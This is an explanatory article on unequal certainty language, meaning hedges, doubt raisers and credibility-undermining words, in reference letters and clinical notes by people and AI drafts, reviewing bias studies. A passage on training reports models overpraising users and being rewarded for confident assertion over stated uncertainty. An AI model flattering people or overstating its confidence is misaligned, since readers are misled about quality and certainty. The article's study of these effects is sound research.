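# Unequal certainty language in AI-drafted evaluations of people

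## What certainty language is and how AI drafts evaluations

Certainty language is wording that shows how sure a writer is of a statement. In an evaluation of a person, it can influence the reader as much as the facts do. Suppose two nurses have the same training, experience and results, and a referee writes "Daniel will run a ward well" about one and "Maria might run a ward well" about the other. The difference between "will" and "might" gives a hospital that reads both letters a reason to prefer Daniel.

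Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft evaluations of people, including reference letters, performance reviews, clinical notes, and the written reasons for loan decisions. A person usually checks and signs the draft. The question is whether the drafts express more doubt about some groups of people than about others when the evidence is the same.

### Hedges, boosters and other signs of doubt

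The "might" in Maria's letter is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a statement, as "seems" and "I believe" also do. A booster, such as "clearly" or "without doubt", strengthens that commitment. The linguist George Lakoff introduced the term hedge in 1972 for "words whose job it is to make things more or less fuzzy", a definition that covers both kinds of word. Hyland (2005), in *Stance and engagement*, separates them, arguing that writers use hedges to present a claim as opinion rather than established fact, and boosters to show conviction and assert common ground with the reader.

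Careful writers hedge often. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, counted 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words across 56 academic articles, from 8.2 in electrical engineering to 20.0 in marketing. Some hedges are simply accurate, since "X may cause Y" is the right thing to write when nobody has shown that X causes Y. Writers also hedge to protect themselves in case they are wrong, or out of courtesy to readers who may disagree. Hyland thinks it is often impossible to attribute a hedge to one motive. A hiring committee likewise can't tell whether a referee wrote "she might do well" because the evidence was thin or merely to be polite.

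Research on reference letters uses a wider category, the doubt raiser, which is a phrase that questions the candidate's fitness. In *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, Madera, Hebl and colleagues (2018) used four types from an earlier study of medical-school letters. Negativity names a weakness ("does not have much teaching experience"). Hedging admits uncertainty. Faint praise is a compliment weak enough to imply criticism, such as "needs only minimum supervision", which implies that the candidate needs some. Irrelevant information, such as a remark that the candidate is active in church, makes the reader wonder why the referee had nothing more relevant to say. Of the 624 letters for psychology posts that they coded, 27% contained faint praise and 18% contained hedging, so counting only hedges misses much of the doubt.

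Medical notes use evidentials, words such as "states" and "claims" that mark a statement as somebody's report and can imply disbelief. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (Lee, Aysola and colleagues, 2024) contrasts "She reports taking all her medications" with "She took all her medications." In the first version, the doctor does not vouch for what the patient said. Lee and colleagues put "claims" and "believes" in a separate class because those verbs also convey that the writer has little certainty.

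Researchers disagree about whether the milder evidentials express doubt. *Testimonial Injustice* (2021) treats three features of clinic notes as signs of disbelief: evidentials, judgment words such as "insists", and quotation marks around the patient's words (as in a "reaction" to a medication). In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) dropped evidentials and quotation marks from their measure, arguing that clinicians often use them without doubting anyone.

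The choice of terms greatly affects the totals. Lee and colleagues found at least one of their 13 terms in 71.0% of 54,936 hospital admission notes, largely because "denies" and "reports" each appeared in about 42% of them. "Claims" appeared in 0.27%. Beach and colleagues searched 13 million notes for explicit terms only and found language that undermined the patient's credibility in 0.82%. The hospitals and types of note also differed, but most of the gap surely comes from the word list. "Denies chest pain" is the standard way to record that a patient has no chest pain, so the narrower list is the better guide to whether a particular note expresses disbelief. The broader list can still reveal wording that clinicians use more for some patients than for others.

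Research on AI drafts often discusses stigmatizing language and agentic or communal language, which are both distinct from hedging. Stigmatizing language is wording in a medical record that doubts, blames or demeans the patient. It can do so without a hedge, as when a note calls a patient "noncompliant." Agentic language describes leading and achieving, while communal language describes warmth and helping others. Communal language can also be certain, as in "She is a caring colleague." If a model uses more communal words about women, researchers still need to count its hedges to learn whether it also hedges more about them.

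### What the doubt is about

The harm a hedge does depends on what it casts doubt on. In a reference, "might do well" casts doubt on the person's ability, and the likely harm is not getting the job. About two thirds of the doubt raisers that Madera and colleagues coded concerned research productivity, the quality research universities value most. They argue that because referees fill their letters with praise, even one doubtful phrase can stand out.

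"Claims to be in pain" casts doubt on the person's word. Beach and colleagues distinguish doubt about a patient's sincerity ("he is adamant that he took the medication") from doubt about the patient's competence as a "historian", the medical term for someone describing their own illness. A "poor historian" may be honest, but either kind of doubt gives the clinician a reason to discount what the patient says. Beach and colleagues list untreated pain, delayed diagnosis and wrong treatment among the possible results.

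"Manages despite her limitations" is harder to spot because it contains no hedge and reads as a compliment. In a care assessment, the phrase bears on the woman's need, and an official rationing home help may conclude that she is coping and needs fewer hours. In a job reference, the same phrase bears on her ability, so any judgment of its effect has to take into account the kind of document it appears in.

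A doctor who writes "probable pneumonia" is expressing doubt about their own inference, because the diagnosis is not yet confirmed. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes such hedging as a core way to document uncertainty and avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. A draft that changed "probable pneumonia" to "pneumonia" would read better but be less accurate, and the next doctor might stop looking for other causes.

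A word's target depends on the sentence around it. Beach and colleagues had to teach their classifier that "he insists he has stopped drinking" casts doubt on what the patient says, while "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" makes him sound demanding without questioning his honesty. Doubt about someone's word can also become doubt about their need. For example, a nurse who reads that a patient "claims" to be in pain may decide that the patient doesn't need a painkiller.

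### The certainty gap

The certainty gap is the average difference in certainty language between drafts about two groups when the underlying facts are the same. Start with *n* fact sheets, numbered *i* = 1 to *n*. For each sheet, have the model write one draft about a member of group A and one about a member of group B. Then

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[H(\text{draft}_{i,A}) - H(\text{draft}_{i,B})\right]$$

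where *H* is either the number of hedges per 1,000 words or a yes-or-no score, 1 if the draft contains any hedge and 0 if it contains none. A positive *G* means more hedging about group A. The same formula works for boosters, where a positive *G* means the opposite, more confidence about group A.

The two versions of *H* can give different values of *G*. If an AI drafts a 400-word letter about Maria and another about Daniel from each of three fact sheets, Maria's letters might contain 6, 4 and 5 hedges, and Daniel's 4, 4 and 3. The differences are then 5, 0 and 5 hedges per 1,000 words, so *G* is about 3.3, or an average of about one and a third more hedges per letter for Maria. On the yes-or-no score, every draft gets a 1 because it contains at least one hedge, so *G* is zero. The yes-or-no version suits rare words such as "claims", while the rate is more informative for common words like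 "may".

The facts about the people being compared must be equal, because a hedge can be justified. Among the applicants Madera and colleagues studied, the men averaged 1.39 years of postdoctoral work and the women 0.72, and a referee may be right to sound less sure about a less experienced candidate. Madera and colleagues therefore adjusted for ten variables, including publications, honors and courses taught, but such an adjustment covers only what a CV shows. The comparison can be much cleaner with a language model. Unlike a referee, a model can write about the same person twice, once as a man and once as a woman, with no memory of the first draft. The two drafts form a counterfactual pair, made from identical facts with only the name, pronouns or stated group changed. Models often respond to the same request in different words from one run to the next, so a single pair proves little. An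 auditor needs many pairs and a statistical test to separate a real gap from chance.

In some documents, a person's group is relevant evidence. Age and sex change the odds of many diseases, so a model may be justified in writing "probable" for a young woman and omitting it for an old man with the same symptoms. This mostly applies to doubt about the writer's own inference, rather than doubt about what the patient reports. A name alone should probably never change how far a clinician believes a report of pain.

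A single count across all targets can hide a difference between groups. Suppose *H* counts both "claims" and "probable", and the notes about group A contain an extra "claims" while the notes about group B contain an extra "probable". *G* is then zero, even though group A has lost credibility and group B has received an honest diagnosis. Counting each target separately avoids this problem.

The count also depends on the lexicon, the fixed list of words and phrases that a program looks for. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a list of 12 hedges, including "might", "perhaps" and any word that begins with "seem", and excludes a match if "not" or another negation appears in the three words before it. Zhou and colleagues merged two older lists into one of 536 terms, and their reviewers marked 386 of those terms as signs of greater uncertainty.

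A short list of hedges makes fewer false matches but misses more. Madera and colleagues quote a real sentence that calls an applicant solid but "unlikely to become a superstar", and another that opens with "I assume" and predicts only "a relatively good teacher". The 12-item list matches nothing in either sentence, because it includes "likely" only as a whole word, which excludes "unlikely", and has no entry for "assume" or "relatively". A longer list makes more false matches. "I believe" belongs on most lists of hedges, yet Madera and colleagues used "I believe that AA will be a solid independent researcher" as the neutral sentence in an experiment on doubt raisers, and many referees would read it as an endorsement.

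Hedges also vary in strength. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked ten English speakers to give a lower and an upper bound for the confidence that each of 80 hedged or confident answers conveyed. The average range ran from about 39% to 61%, and for some answers different people's ranges did not overlap. *G* measures how often a draft hedges, so it does not capture how much doubt readers take from the draft.

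### What goes into a draft

The four kinds of document differ in how much the model has to make up. For a reference letter, the input may be no more than a name, a position and a few achievements, and the model supplies the adjectives, the predictions and the degree of confidence. Teachers started using AI for recommendation letters early. About a third of US high school teachers had done so, according to a survey by the research organization foundry10 reported in *Teachers Use This High Tech Hack to Knock Out Recommendation Letters* (Klein, 2024).

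*Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications* (Hawthorne, Tamburini and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI detector flagged 44 of 250 letters (17.6%) for applicants to one surgical training program in the 2024–25 cycle, up from 5.0% a year earlier. The detector also flagged 5.6% of letters from 2022–23, when ChatGPT had only just appeared, and in an earlier test it had misjudged about 5% of human-written documents. About five percentage points of the 2024–25 figure therefore look like error. The true share of AI-drafted letters that cycle may have been nearer one in eight, or higher if the detector missed AI drafts that referees had reworked.

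A performance review starts from a manager's notes, sometimes with feedback from colleagues. Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025) gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, whose managers use an internal chatbot to help with evaluations but are not allowed to use it to assign scores or decide promotions. The article doesn't report how common such use is across companies. Lawyers quoted in it say that pay, promotion and layoffs all draw on the review, so a flaw in the review affects all three.

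If managers already write more tentatively about some employees in their notes, a model can reproduce the difference without adding to it. A counterfactual pair built from one set of notes will then show no gap, because it measures only what the model adds. Detecting the original difference requires comparing managers' notes about different employees.

Clinicians increasingly use ambient scribes, software that records a medical visit, converts the speech to text and drafts a note for the clinician to revise and sign. Patients and doctors talk in everyday language, so the model has to reword remarks like "it's been hurting since Tuesday" for the record. It can state the pain as a fact, or write that the patient "reports" or "claims" it. For other care summaries, the model starts from a written case file and condenses wording that earlier staff chose.

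By 2025, 62% of 2,784 US hospitals that use the Epic record system had adopted an ambient AI tool, according to Rollins School of Public Health's *Nearly Two-Thirds of U.S. Hospitals Using Epic Have Adopted Ambient AI*. This figure overstates daily use because it counts every hospital whose parent health system had installed a tool or was installing one. Individual doctors report less use. In the American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report*, 28% of physicians surveyed in early 2026 used AI to document billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024.

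For credit decisions, a model can use a loan file to draft a narrative for the colleague who approves the loan, or the reasons given to a refused applicant. The file contains the applicant's income, existing debts, and repayment history, the amount and purpose of the loan, and perhaps a loan officer's remarks. Because most of this is numbers, the model has less room to invent than it does in a reference letter, but it still has to choose between "her income covers the payments" and "her income appears to cover the payments".

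## Unequal doubt in letters and medical notes written by people

Language models learn to write from text that people wrote, and many drafting tools also start from the user's notes. If referees and clinicians already express more doubt about some groups than others, a model may reproduce that pattern. Most of the research covers documents from before 2023, when few referees or clinicians had AI drafting tools, so it describes people's own habits.

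Studies of real documents can't measure the certainty gap directly, because these documents don't come in pairs that differ only in the person's group. Researchers instead compare documents about different people and adjust for known differences between those people. Any remaining gap could come from bias or from differences the researchers couldn't observe.

### Letters for medical faculty

For *Exploring the color of glass*, Trix and Psenka (2003) read 312 letters of recommendation, 89 about women, 222 about men and one about a couple, for people whom a large American medical school hired between 1992 and 1995. They had set out to study negative language, but came to think that open criticism was only one way a letter could make its reader hesitate. They listed six kinds of doubt raisers. Madera and colleagues later used a version without two of these: potentially negative remarks ("he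 responds well to feedback") and unexplained ones, such as mentioning that an applicant had left the laboratory without saying why.

At least one doubt raiser appeared in 24% of the letters about women and 12% of those about men. Letters with any doubt raisers had an average of 1.7 for women and 1.3 for men, so the average across all letters was about 0.41 for women and 0.16 for men.

Some of the most damaging examples read as praise. One referee wrote that a woman's performance "was especially impressive" given the difficulties in her personal life, then described her medical problems in detail. The letter ended by recommending her "without reservation". Trix and Psenka call this kind of praise apparent commendation, and a program that counts hedges would mostly miss it.

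A program would also find nothing in a letter that leaves out what the reader needs. Trix and Psenka expected every letter to cover the referee's relationship with the applicant, something specific about the applicant's record, and an evaluation of it. They found that 15% of the letters about women lacked at least one of these, compared with 6% of those about men. In one, the department chairman called a psychiatrist "knowledgeable, pleasant, and easy to get along with" but mentioned nothing she had done.

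Madera and colleagues later criticized the study because Trix and Psenka coded the letters themselves, knew each applicant's gender and were looking for gender differences. That is a serious weakness when the coder has to decide whether a phrase is faint praise. Trix and Psenka did report a p-value of .01 for doubt raisers, although Madera and colleagues wrote that the study used no inferential statistics. But Trix and Psenka did not account for having about three letters per applicant, which are not independent evidence, or adjust for the applicants' records.

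The school released letters only for the people it had hired, so Trix and Psenka may not have seen the letters that raised the most doubt. It is impossible to tell whether this narrowed or widened the gap.

### A blinded count of doubt raisers

Madera and colleagues designed their first study to fix these problems. Their 624 letters were written for 85 women and 89 men, both successful and unsuccessful applicants for eight assistant professorships in psychology at a research university in the southern United States. The researchers removed names, institutions and every sign of the applicant's or referee's gender. Three coders who did not know the purpose of the study then counted the doubt raisers of each type in each letter and rated on a nine-point scale how much of each type it contained. The coders agreed closely with one another.

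Madera and colleagues combined the counts and ratings into one standardized score and analyzed it with a multilevel model, which treats letters as grouped by applicant. The model included the ten controls, such as the ranking of the applicant's university and the length of the letter. Differences between applicants accounted for 14% of the variation in doubt. The other 86% was between letters about the same applicant, so whether a letter raised doubt depended far more on who wrote it than on whom it was about.

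Letters about women still scored higher after the adjustment. The unadjusted counts were:

| | Letters about women | Letters about men |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt raisers per letter | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| At least one doubt raiser | 54% | 51% |
| Two or more | 13% | 7% |
| Any hedging | 20% | 15% |
| Any faint praise | 30% | 24% |
| Any negativity | 14% | 10% |
| Any irrelevant information | 12% | 16% |

Letters about women and men were almost equally likely to raise any doubt. The difference was mainly in letters that raised doubt repeatedly, which were nearly twice as common for women. Irrelevant information was more common in letters about men, although the adjusted scores did not differ significantly. The adjusted differences in hedging, faint praise and negativity were all significant.

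To judge the size of the gap, divide the difference between the two average scores by their typical spread. Letters about women averaged 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.69, and letters about men averaged −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.51, so

$$d = \frac{0.12 - (-0.05)}{\sqrt{(0.69^2 + 0.51^2)/2}} = \frac{0.17}{0.61} \approx 0.28$$

Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Even 0.28 may overstate the gap, because the same calculation on the raw counts gives about 0.17, and using the model's estimate of the difference gives about 0.19. The referees wrote one extra doubt raiser for every seven letters about women. With about 3.6 letters per applicant, that is half an extra doubt raiser in each woman's file. A gap that small would be hard to notice in a single letter, but it could matter in a close competition if readers react to one doubtful phrase. Madera and colleagues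 tested whether they do in a second study.

Female referees raised doubt about women as often as male referees did, so the gap is hard to blame on a few men with old-fashioned views.

The controls can't capture how original someone's ideas were or how well they ran a project, both of which a referee is supposed to know. Bias is a plausible explanation for the remaining difference, particularly since the coders were blind, but the study cannot rule out that some of the doubt was deserved.

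### Whether the pattern holds in other letters

Madera and colleagues are often cited for finding that recommendation letters for women raise more doubt and use more communal and less agentic language. Both findings come from the same set of letters, so they are not independent evidence of bias.

Bernstein, Macy and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Particle Physics and Social Science Recommendations*, examined a much larger set and found little sign of bias against women. The 2,206 letters, written from 2011 to 2017, supported applicants for posts in experimental particle physics at Fermilab, a US national laboratory, and in psychology and sociology at Cornell University. The researchers expected more bias in physics, where only about 15% of faculty are women. A program counted words from eight lists, including agentic, communal and "standout" words such as "outstanding". In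 both fields, letters about women did not use more communal words, or fewer agentic or standout words, than letters about men. Male physicists used about one more word for hard work per letter when writing about women, but they also used fewer negative words. The word "brilliant" appeared nearly three times as often in letters about female physicists as in those about male physicists.

This is good evidence that letter writers in those fields are not generally cooler toward women, but much weaker evidence about doubt. Bernstein and colleagues decided not to count doubt raisers because physicists routinely qualify what they know, with remarks such as "I cannot assess their analysis skills". In large collaborations such remarks are often just honest, and a simple count would mix them with doubt about the applicant.

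Bernstein and colleagues read every letter by hand and report fewer than six statements resembling doubt raisers, all about men. Madera and colleagues' coders found at least one doubt raiser in 52% of their letters. Fields surely don't differ by that much. Bernstein and colleagues seem to have looked for blunt statements, such as that a candidate was only average or had arrived with a weak background, and would have missed most of the faint praise that accounts for many of the doubt raisers counted in psychology.

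In the social science letters, women used more communal words than men did, whoever they were writing about, and female applicants had more female referees. This raises a question about the older findings on communal language, because an analysis that ignored the referee's gender could mistake female referees' writing style for a stereotype about female applicants. That explanation doesn't work for doubt raisers, because Madera and colleagues found no effect of the referee's gender on them.

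Other studies of letter strength also conflict. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 2016 study of letters for geoscience fellowships, in which women were half as likely as men to receive an excellent letter rather than a good one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science* summarizes a 2023 review by Ceci, Kahn and Williams, who concluded from data for 2000 to 2020 that women were as likely as men to receive strong letters. Ceci and Williams also worked on the physics study, so the review is not fully independent of it. Neither result shows whether letter writers express more doubt about women than about men, because a strong letter can still contain a hedge.

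Few later studies count expressions of doubt. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* describes an analysis of letters for 332 applicants to surgical training, in which referees used doubt raisers most often about women. Madera and colleagues cite another analysis of letters for medical training posts, in which letters about women contained more tentative phrases, such as "she might".

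By contrast, Rana, Malerba and Shanker (2026), in *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation*, found no significant gender difference in doubt raisers or in any of their other main measures. They studied 431 letters from 2021–22 for applicants to one neurology training program in New York. When they split the results by the referee's academic rank, doubt-raiser scores were, if anything, higher for men. However, they counted doubt raisers using a word list with entries such as "average" and "shows improvement", and the list seems to have matched very little. The results give no doubt-raiser score at all for associate professors writing about women. A human coder would probably have caught much more.

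Rana and colleagues also compared letters by race and again found no significant difference. However, they had only 72 letters about Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants, too few to detect a gap as small as the one between women and men in psychology. They grouped Asian applicants with White applicants, so their comparison could not have shown a difference between those two groups.

Other research on race in letters mostly measures things other than certainty, such as whether referees describe applicants in agentic or communal terms. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* describes two such studies of applicants for medical training. In radiology, referees used more agentic language about White and Asian applicants than about others. In general surgery, they were more likely to describe Black and Hispanic applicants in communal than in agentic terms.

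*Why so Few, Still?* describes an experiment in which researchers asked 238 psychologists to review a CV that carried either a woman's or a man's name. The psychologists made four times as many doubt-raising comments when the name was a woman's. The CVs were otherwise identical, so differences in achievement can't explain the result. But it may not apply to letters, because a referee who has worked with someone for years knows much more about them than a reviewer reading a stranger's CV.

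*Picture an Astronomer* (2025), a set of recommendations on keeping people in astrophysics, notes that methods in this area of research vary so widely that the degree of gender bias is hard to quantify. Studies in which people judged phrases in context suggest that writers express more doubt about women, while the clearest null result comes from a study that used a word list. Most likely, there is a small gap in some fields and perhaps none in others. Nearly all of the letters come from American universities and hospitals, so they provide little evidence about references for ordinary jobs.

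### Doubt about what patients say

A clinician who doubts a patient's word may be committing testimonial injustice, which means believing a speaker less because of a prejudice about the speaker. Beach and colleagues take the idea from *Epistemic Injustice*, a 2007 book by the philosopher Miranda Fricker. The definition requires prejudice. A doctor who doubts a patient's account of his drinking because the patient is Black commits testimonial injustice, but one who doubts it because a blood test contradicts it does not, even if the laboratory mixed up the samples.

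Medical records can show whether clinicians write more doubtfully about one group than another, but not why they do so or whether the patients were telling the truth.

Lee and colleagues made this comparison in admission notes that 1,249 clinicians wrote at three hospitals between 2018 and 2023. They report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the share of cases where it happens divided by the share where it doesn't, and a ratio of 1 means two groups have the same odds. After adjustment for age, sex, insurance, other illnesses and several other factors, the odds that a note contained a doubt term were 1.21 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 1.28).

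The difference is smaller than "21% higher odds" may suggest. If 70% of notes about White patients contained a doubt term, an odds ratio of 1.21 would mean that about 74% of notes about Black patients did. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern among patients in intensive care and at each of the three hospitals, though its size varied between hospitals. The patient's sex did not change the pattern.

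When Lee and colleagues split the terms into two classes, the odds ratio was 1.27 for "claims" and "believes", and 1.41 for evidentials such as "reports" and "denies". They don't explain why the ratio for evidentials is higher than the overall 1.21. The two should be very close, because "claims" and "believes" each appear in fewer than 1% of notes, so evidentials account for almost all uses of the listed terms. The overall figure is safer to use because it was their planned main result.

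### Whether "denies" is only a convention

Many clinicians would answer that words such as "denies" and "complains" mean nothing. Doctors have written them for nearly 200 years, and medical students learn them from their seniors. Lee and colleagues accept much of this. They think clinicians may use the words to sound impartial, and leave open whether the words reflect what the writer believed.

But a convention that everyone applies to every patient would produce no racial gap. To explain the gap, its use has to vary with something that also varies by race, such as which clinician writes the note. If doctors who write "denies" in every note happen to treat more Black patients, a gap would appear even if each doctor wrote about all patients the same way. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the habits of each clinician and hospital, and the gap remained.

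Another possibility is that notes about Black patients are longer or wordier in general. Lee and colleagues checked this by counting doubt terms relative to note length, and the association held. They also ran the same analysis on words such as "a" and "the", which express no doubt. A difference in overall style should affect these words too, but they showed no association with race.

Neither check accounts for which questions the doctor asked. A doctor who asks about chest pain, alcohol and drugs, and hears "no" each time, may write "denies" three times. If doctors ask Black patients more of these questions, "denies" will appear more often in their notes even if no doctor believes them less. Lee and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were overall, but not for why they were admitted or what they were asked. Unequal questioning might well be unfair, but it would be a different problem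 from disbelief.

Even so, convention is not a convincing explanation of the whole gap, partly because the gap also appears in words that no convention requires.

### Words that openly question a patient

Beach and colleagues searched for such words in 13 million notes written between 2016 and 2023 in a health system in the mid-Atlantic United States. They counted doubts about sincerity, including "malingering" (faking an illness), separately from doubts about competence. They also looked for phrases that support a patient's credibility, such as "good historian."

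By their counts, about 1.1% of notes about Black patients contained undermining language, against 0.7% of notes about White patients. These shares are small, but each patient has many notes. If no patient had more than one such note, clinicians would have questioned the credibility of about 11% of Black patients and 6% of White patients. The true figures must be lower, because some patients surely had several.

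The unadjusted odds ratio for Black patients was 1.55. It fell to 1.29 after adjustment for factors including age, insurance, the clinician's role, the hospital department, and diagnoses of substance use disorder or severe mental illness. Adjusting for those diagnoses is debatable. A clinician may have good reason to question some histories from patients who misuse drugs, but if clinicians are also quicker to give Black patients that diagnosis, the adjustment would hide part of the bias. The adjusted odds ratios below are relative to White patients, and an asterisk marks a result that is statistically compatible with no difference.

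| Patients | Questions sincerity | Questions competence | Any undermining language | Supports credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.16 | 1.50 | 1.29 | 0.82 |
| Hispanic | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.99* | 0.95* |
| Asian | 0.74 | 0.95* | 0.85 | 1.30 |

Notes about Black patients contained more doubt and less support in every column. The gap was widest for competence, and the phrase "poor historian" accounted for most of it. Some physicians argue that doctors often use this phrase when they themselves have failed to take a good history. If so, part of the gap may come from poor communication with Black patients, which also harms them but is different from thinking them unreliable.

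Clinicians questioned sincerity less often in Hispanic patients than in White patients, but questioned competence more often. The overall figure for Hispanic patients combines these opposite differences, so it shows neither. Beach and colleagues suspect that language barriers among older patients explain some of the doubt about competence.

Clinicians expressed less doubt about Asian patients than about White patients, and more explicit support. Beach and colleagues suggest that this support could itself reflect a stereotype. Clinicians may expect a patient who looks foreign to them to give a muddled history, and write "good historian" when the patient turns out to be clear.

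For Black patients, the pattern was reversed for one group of terms. After adjustment, clinicians were less likely to describe Black patients as "drug seeking" or "narcotic seeking" than they were to describe other patients that way. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians know the stereotype and avoid the phrase. If so, clinicians can drop one notorious expression and still use "insists" and "poor historian" unequally.

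Unlike Lee and colleagues, Beach and colleagues did not adjust for each clinician's habits or for the hospital. If a few clinics where everybody writes "poor historian" see more Black patients, they could account for some of the difference. Lee and colleagues avoided that problem but relied mostly on words that may not express doubt. Despite these different weaknesses, both studies found a difference in the same direction for Black patients, as did the smaller clinic study from 2021, *Testimonial Injustice*. Together, the three studies make a reasonably strong case that American clinicians write more doubtfully about Black patients. They can't show that any particular clinician is prejudiced, and Beach and colleagues explicitly avoid that claim.

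### Stigmatizing language in birth records

Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, studied the records of 18,646 patients who gave birth at two hospitals in the northeastern United States between 2017 and 2019. They used a language model trained to classify whole sentences, because a phrase such as "emotionally distraught" can be judgmental or sympathetic depending on the sentence. They looked for four kinds of stigmatizing language, including descriptions of a patient as difficult and doubts about her credibility.

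Clinicians had used at least one kind when describing 54.9% of Black patients and 46.7% of White patients. The odds ratio was 1.39 before adjustment, 1.22 after adjustment for age, marital status, insurance and language, and 1.16 after further adjustment for details of the birth, such as whether it was a cesarean. The race data are rough, because the hospitals had not recorded race or ethnicity for 45% of patients and the researchers estimated it from names and addresses.

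Black patients' records also contained more positive language, such as statements that a patient had made her own decision about pain relief. Hulchafo and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be overcompensating for bias. A simpler explanation is that Black patients' records contained more text, which gives every kind of language more chances to appear. The researchers analyzed shorter and longer hospital stays separately and found similar results, but they did not adjust for the number of words.

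The model found doubt about credibility in the records of only 16 patients, two of them Black, which is too few to show whether clinicians believed Black mothers less. The number is small partly because of how the researchers defined their categories. They give "patient endorses numbness" as an example of positive language that respects the patient's point of view, whereas Lee and colleagues count "endorses" as a term of doubt.

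## What a model adds when it writes a reference letter

A language model writes a reference letter from the request alone, whereas a human referee has usually met the candidate. For *What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, 2024), research assistants asked ChatGPT for 1,400 recommendation letters. When one request gave only the name Nicholas and the letter's purpose, an early career award, ChatGPT credited him with "groundbreaking discoveries and advancements in his field". Given the same request for Abigail, it praised her positive attitude, humility and willingness to help others, and called her "a deserving candidate". Neither passage contains a hedge, but a committee that read both would probably think Nicholas was the stronger scientist.

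### From a few facts to a full letter

*AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes two main ways referees use AI tools. Some write a rough draft and have the model tidy it. Lisa Daniels Torrisi, who teaches critical care medicine at Emory University, uploads bullet points and gets paragraphs back. Others supply loose facts and let the model write. Ronald Rodriguez, a urology professor in Texas, types his impressions in no particular order, for example that a student is kind, very intelligent and unusually independent, and gets an organized draft in about 30 seconds. He leaves out identifying details to protect the student's privacy, but his notes still contain "he", which reveals the student's gender.

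The model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word from the request, the draft so far and patterns in the human writing it learned from. Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, said in Scientific American's *ChatGPT Replicates Gender Bias in Recommendation Letters* that historical records have often depicted men as active workers and women as passive objects. If "warm" follows women's names more often than men's in the model's training text, the model will tend to repeat the pattern. The effect can also build on itself, because once a draft has called Kelly warm, "well-liked" becomes a more natural continuation than "formidable".

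These associations can influence a letter most when the model has few facts about the person. Kaplan's requests were 11 to 17 words long, so ChatGPT had to invent nearly everything in the letters. When a referee supplies a page of notes, the model has much less to invent.

After a model has learned from text, its developers usually train it further on people's preferences between pairs of answers. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that express uncertainty, so the training rewards confident assertion. The paper's argument is philosophical, but Terranova and colleagues also note that reward models, which score answers during this training, tend to give higher scores to highly confident answers.

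The same training may encourage praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2026) measured how often models praised users more than the quality of their contribution and their expected ability warranted. The rate was 12.0% of responses for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% for GPT-5.4 and 32.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. It depended heavily on the subject. Claude overpraised users in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of those about chemistry, where an answer is plainly right or wrong. A reference letter is closer to moral reasoning, since nobody can look up whether someone is "outstanding". But the study measured praise of the user, so its results are only indirect evidence about praise of a candidate.

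People don't always prefer flattery, either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, across three collections of human preferences, people chose the more validating answer somewhat more often on average. But ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

ChatGPT's letters are full of praise. Kaplan planned to compare their emotional tone but dropped the analysis because nearly every letter scored 0.99, which left too little variation to study.

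If almost every AI-written draft is glowing, open hedges may be rare for everyone, and unequal doubt might instead appear as faint praise or a missing superlative. One candidate might be called "among the best students I have taught" and another "a pleasure to teach". The certainty gap would then be close to zero for hedges but not for boosters. No published study seems to have tested this hypothesis by having people code faint praise in AI-written letters, though several have measured something related.

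### Letters from a name, an age and an occupation

*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential study of gender bias in these letters. It tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small Stanford model. Both are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In the first experiment, they gave ChatGPT only a name, gender, age and occupation, and collected 120 letters. They then counted words from nine lists and compared men's and women's letters using an odds ratio,

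$$OR = \frac{m/(M-m)}{w/(W-w)}$$

where *m* is the number of words from a list in the men's letters, *M* is the total number of words compared in those letters, and *w* and *W* are the same counts for women. A ratio above 1 means the words were more typical of men's letters.

| Word list | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Masculine | 1.25 |
| Agentic | 1.18 |
| Ability | 1.08 |
| Leadership | 1.07 |
| Standout | 1.06 |
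| Professional | 1.00 |
| Communal | 0.91 |
| Feminine | 0.85 |
| Personal | 0.84 |

Every word list except "professional" differed in the stereotyped direction, but the differences were small. If 2% of the words in women's letters were agentic, a ratio of 1.18 would mean about 2.35% in men's letters, or about one extra agentic word in a 300-word letter. Wan and colleagues call this experiment preliminary and give no margins of error for the ratios. The "standout" list comes closest to testing for missing superlatives, but its ratio of 1.06, from 120 letters, could easily be due to chance.

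### Letters from the same biography

The second experiment was closer to real use because the model had facts to work from. Wan and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia and changed the names and genders, so that each biography produced one male and one female candidate with the same career. After discarding failed attempts, they had 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca. They also tried Vicuna and StableLM but excluded them after checking how often each model produced a usable letter.

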